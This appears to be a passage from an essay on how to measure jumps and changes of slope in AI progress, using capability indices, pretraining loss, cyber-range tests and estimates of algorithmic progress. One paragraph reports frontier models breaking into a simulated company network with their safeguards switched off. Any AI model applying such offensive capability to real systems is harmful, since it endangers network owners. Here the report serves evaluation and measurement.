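The discontinuity is less than 4.3 months, whatever the date of the earlier record. If two months had passed since then, the discontinuity would be a little over two months. Bogaart and colleagues call the rise notable and above the earlier trend, but add that it is "just one data point". Both descriptions are fair, since a rise can stand out from a trend while being only a few months ahead of it.

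Before 2024, the index rose about half as fast, so five points would take nearly nine months on that older trend, still far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. A model would have needed a score above 300 to be ten years ahead of the current trend. As with memory chips, progress is so fast that a jump measured in years is almost impossible, so finding none would not reassure someone worried about sudden change.

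Small differences in the index also deserve some caution. Epoch AI changed its scoring method around the time of the record, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, or almost four weeks of progress. Bogaart and colleagues give only a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Models are more likely to set records when their scores happen to be a little too high, so some of the smaller steps between records may be noise.

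### A jump or a change of slope

The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss looks more dramatic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

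Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found the change of slope in these figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. They date the change, from 0.022 a year to 0.156, to February 2026. A year at the new rate equals about seven years at the old one, so the loss would be six years ahead of the old trend after one year and ten years ahead after about 20 months. This could happen without any single model being far ahead of the one before. An analyst who saw only the first and last models of those 20 months would record a ten-year jump, while one who saw every model might record none.

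The data may not be good enough to tell a change of slope from a jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this explanation. If so, the slope of 0.022 includes a long delay and understates how fast pretraining normally improves. AI Impacts' method would find little or no discontinuity if the late progress only returned the series to its earlier trend. Very few of the 13 models came before the delay, so the earlier trend is mostly guesswork.

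The break could also be partly an artefact, a possibility that the philosopher Toby Ord raised. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small set of text for the test. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces when it introduced GPT-4o. If the figures don't correct for this, the unit changed partway through the series, a fault that the Santa Fe collectors tried to avoid.

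METR's graph of capability scores for Anthropic's models is similarly ambiguous. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. According to dprkay, METR's analysis rules out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. With so few models, a larger jump and a smaller change of slope can often fit the data about as well as the reverse.

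Combining data from different companies can hide when such breaks occur. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, separates the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The series for the best model from any company follows whichever company is ahead, so it mixes the two. An analyst therefore has to decide whether AI counts as one trend or several before dividing by the number of trends.

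Whether a jump appears can also depend on the measure used. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains models on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so a count of jumps based on loss would miss the whole 22-point difference.

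Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a better test for changes of slope. It fits several curves to the earlier data, such as a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compares how well they predict data not used in the fitting. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examines. A count of jumps would miss this acceleration.

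### Tests that a model passes or fails

A pass-or-fail test can change much more abruptly than loss or the index. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

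AI Impacts' method can't give the size of this jump in years, because it would have to divide by the past rate of progress, which was zero since no earlier model had succeeded. An analyst could call the jump infinite, but the same would be true of the first success on any test.

Steady improvement can also produce a sudden change in the result. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, a model has to complete all of them, and its chance of failing at each step halves with every release:

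| Release | Chance of failing at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% |

The second column improves at a constant rate, while the third goes from almost no successes to mostly successes. With only a few attempts per model, the first release would probably fail every time and the last might well succeed every time. If testers skipped the releases in between, the change would look instantaneous. A record of how many steps each model completed would help show whether the institute's result arose this way.

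For some purposes, the pass-or-fail measure is still the right one, even though it can't give a jump rate comparable with one for the price of styrene. The owner of a network cares whether attackers get in, and a model that completes 19 of the 20 steps may do little harm.

A model's success on one test is also weak evidence of when it will pass another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had beaten the cyber range. An analyst who chose tests after seeing the results could make the same model look like a breakthrough or a disappointment.

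### When the past rate is itself an estimate

Some AI series track algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing power or data a model needs to reach the same performance. Researchers don't observe this directly, but usually infer it from the improvement that increases in computing power and data don't explain. If they attribute too much or too little improvement to those increases, they get the past rate of algorithmic progress wrong, and also the size of every jump measured against it.

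*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines a well-known attempt to estimate this progress, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). The model in Ho et al. assumes that algorithms improve steadily with the calendar year and are equally good across developers in any given year. But some developers have better algorithms than others in the same year, and developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

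In Whitfill's simplified version, the loss L depends on the amount of data D and the year Y:

ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year Y − βε

Here β is the benefit from more data, β_year is the yearly benefit from better algorithms, and ε is the part of a developer's algorithmic quality that the researchers can't see. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. If ε is related to D, a regression that leaves out ε gives the wrong β and so the wrong rate.

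The error could go either way. Developers with the most data may also have the best algorithms, in which case the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and understates algorithmic progress. Or a developer with excellent algorithms may collect less data because it is already ahead, in which case the regression overstates algorithmic progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases, using the real years and amounts of data from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was -0.5. Whitfill warns that these figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, so they only indicate how large the problem could be.

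Now suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient in its use of data, one year after the previous advance:

| Past rate used | Years of progress in a tenfold gain | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5% a year (too low) | 14.0 | 13.0 years |
| 45% a year (true) | 5.1 | 4.1 years |
| 93% a year (too high) | 2.5 | 1.5 years |

Only the first row passes the ten-year threshold, and it does so because the past rate is wrong.

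Some evidence suggests that the real estimates are too high. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, this difference means that Ho and colleagues overstate algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine, and that an advance that looks like 18 months of progress really represents more than 13 years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data.

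Even without selection bias, the usual calculation can create an apparent jump. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers often assume capability equals algorithmic quality multiplied by computing power, and divide capability by computing power to find algorithmic quality. But many past algorithmic improvements have mainly helped large models. In the paper's extreme example, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is computing power, so better algorithms are useless until computing power is high enough to exploit them.

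Suppose A stays at 100 while a developer raises T from 10 to 50, and capability rises from 100 to 2,500. Dividing capability by T gives an apparent algorithmic quality of 10 before the change and 50 after it. The calculation therefore shows a fivefold advance in algorithms, even though nobody improved them.

More direct methods also leave the past rate uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that capability for a given amount of training computation rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, depending on the models compared. A gain of one unit could therefore represent ten years of progress or less than eight months.

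Whitfill suggests two ways to get a better estimate. Researchers could run experiments that assign computing power or algorithms at random, or find something that changed how much computing power developers used without affecting their algorithms. Until then, anyone measuring a jump in algorithmic progress should calculate its size at several plausible past rates, and be wary of a jump that passes the threshold at only one of those rates.
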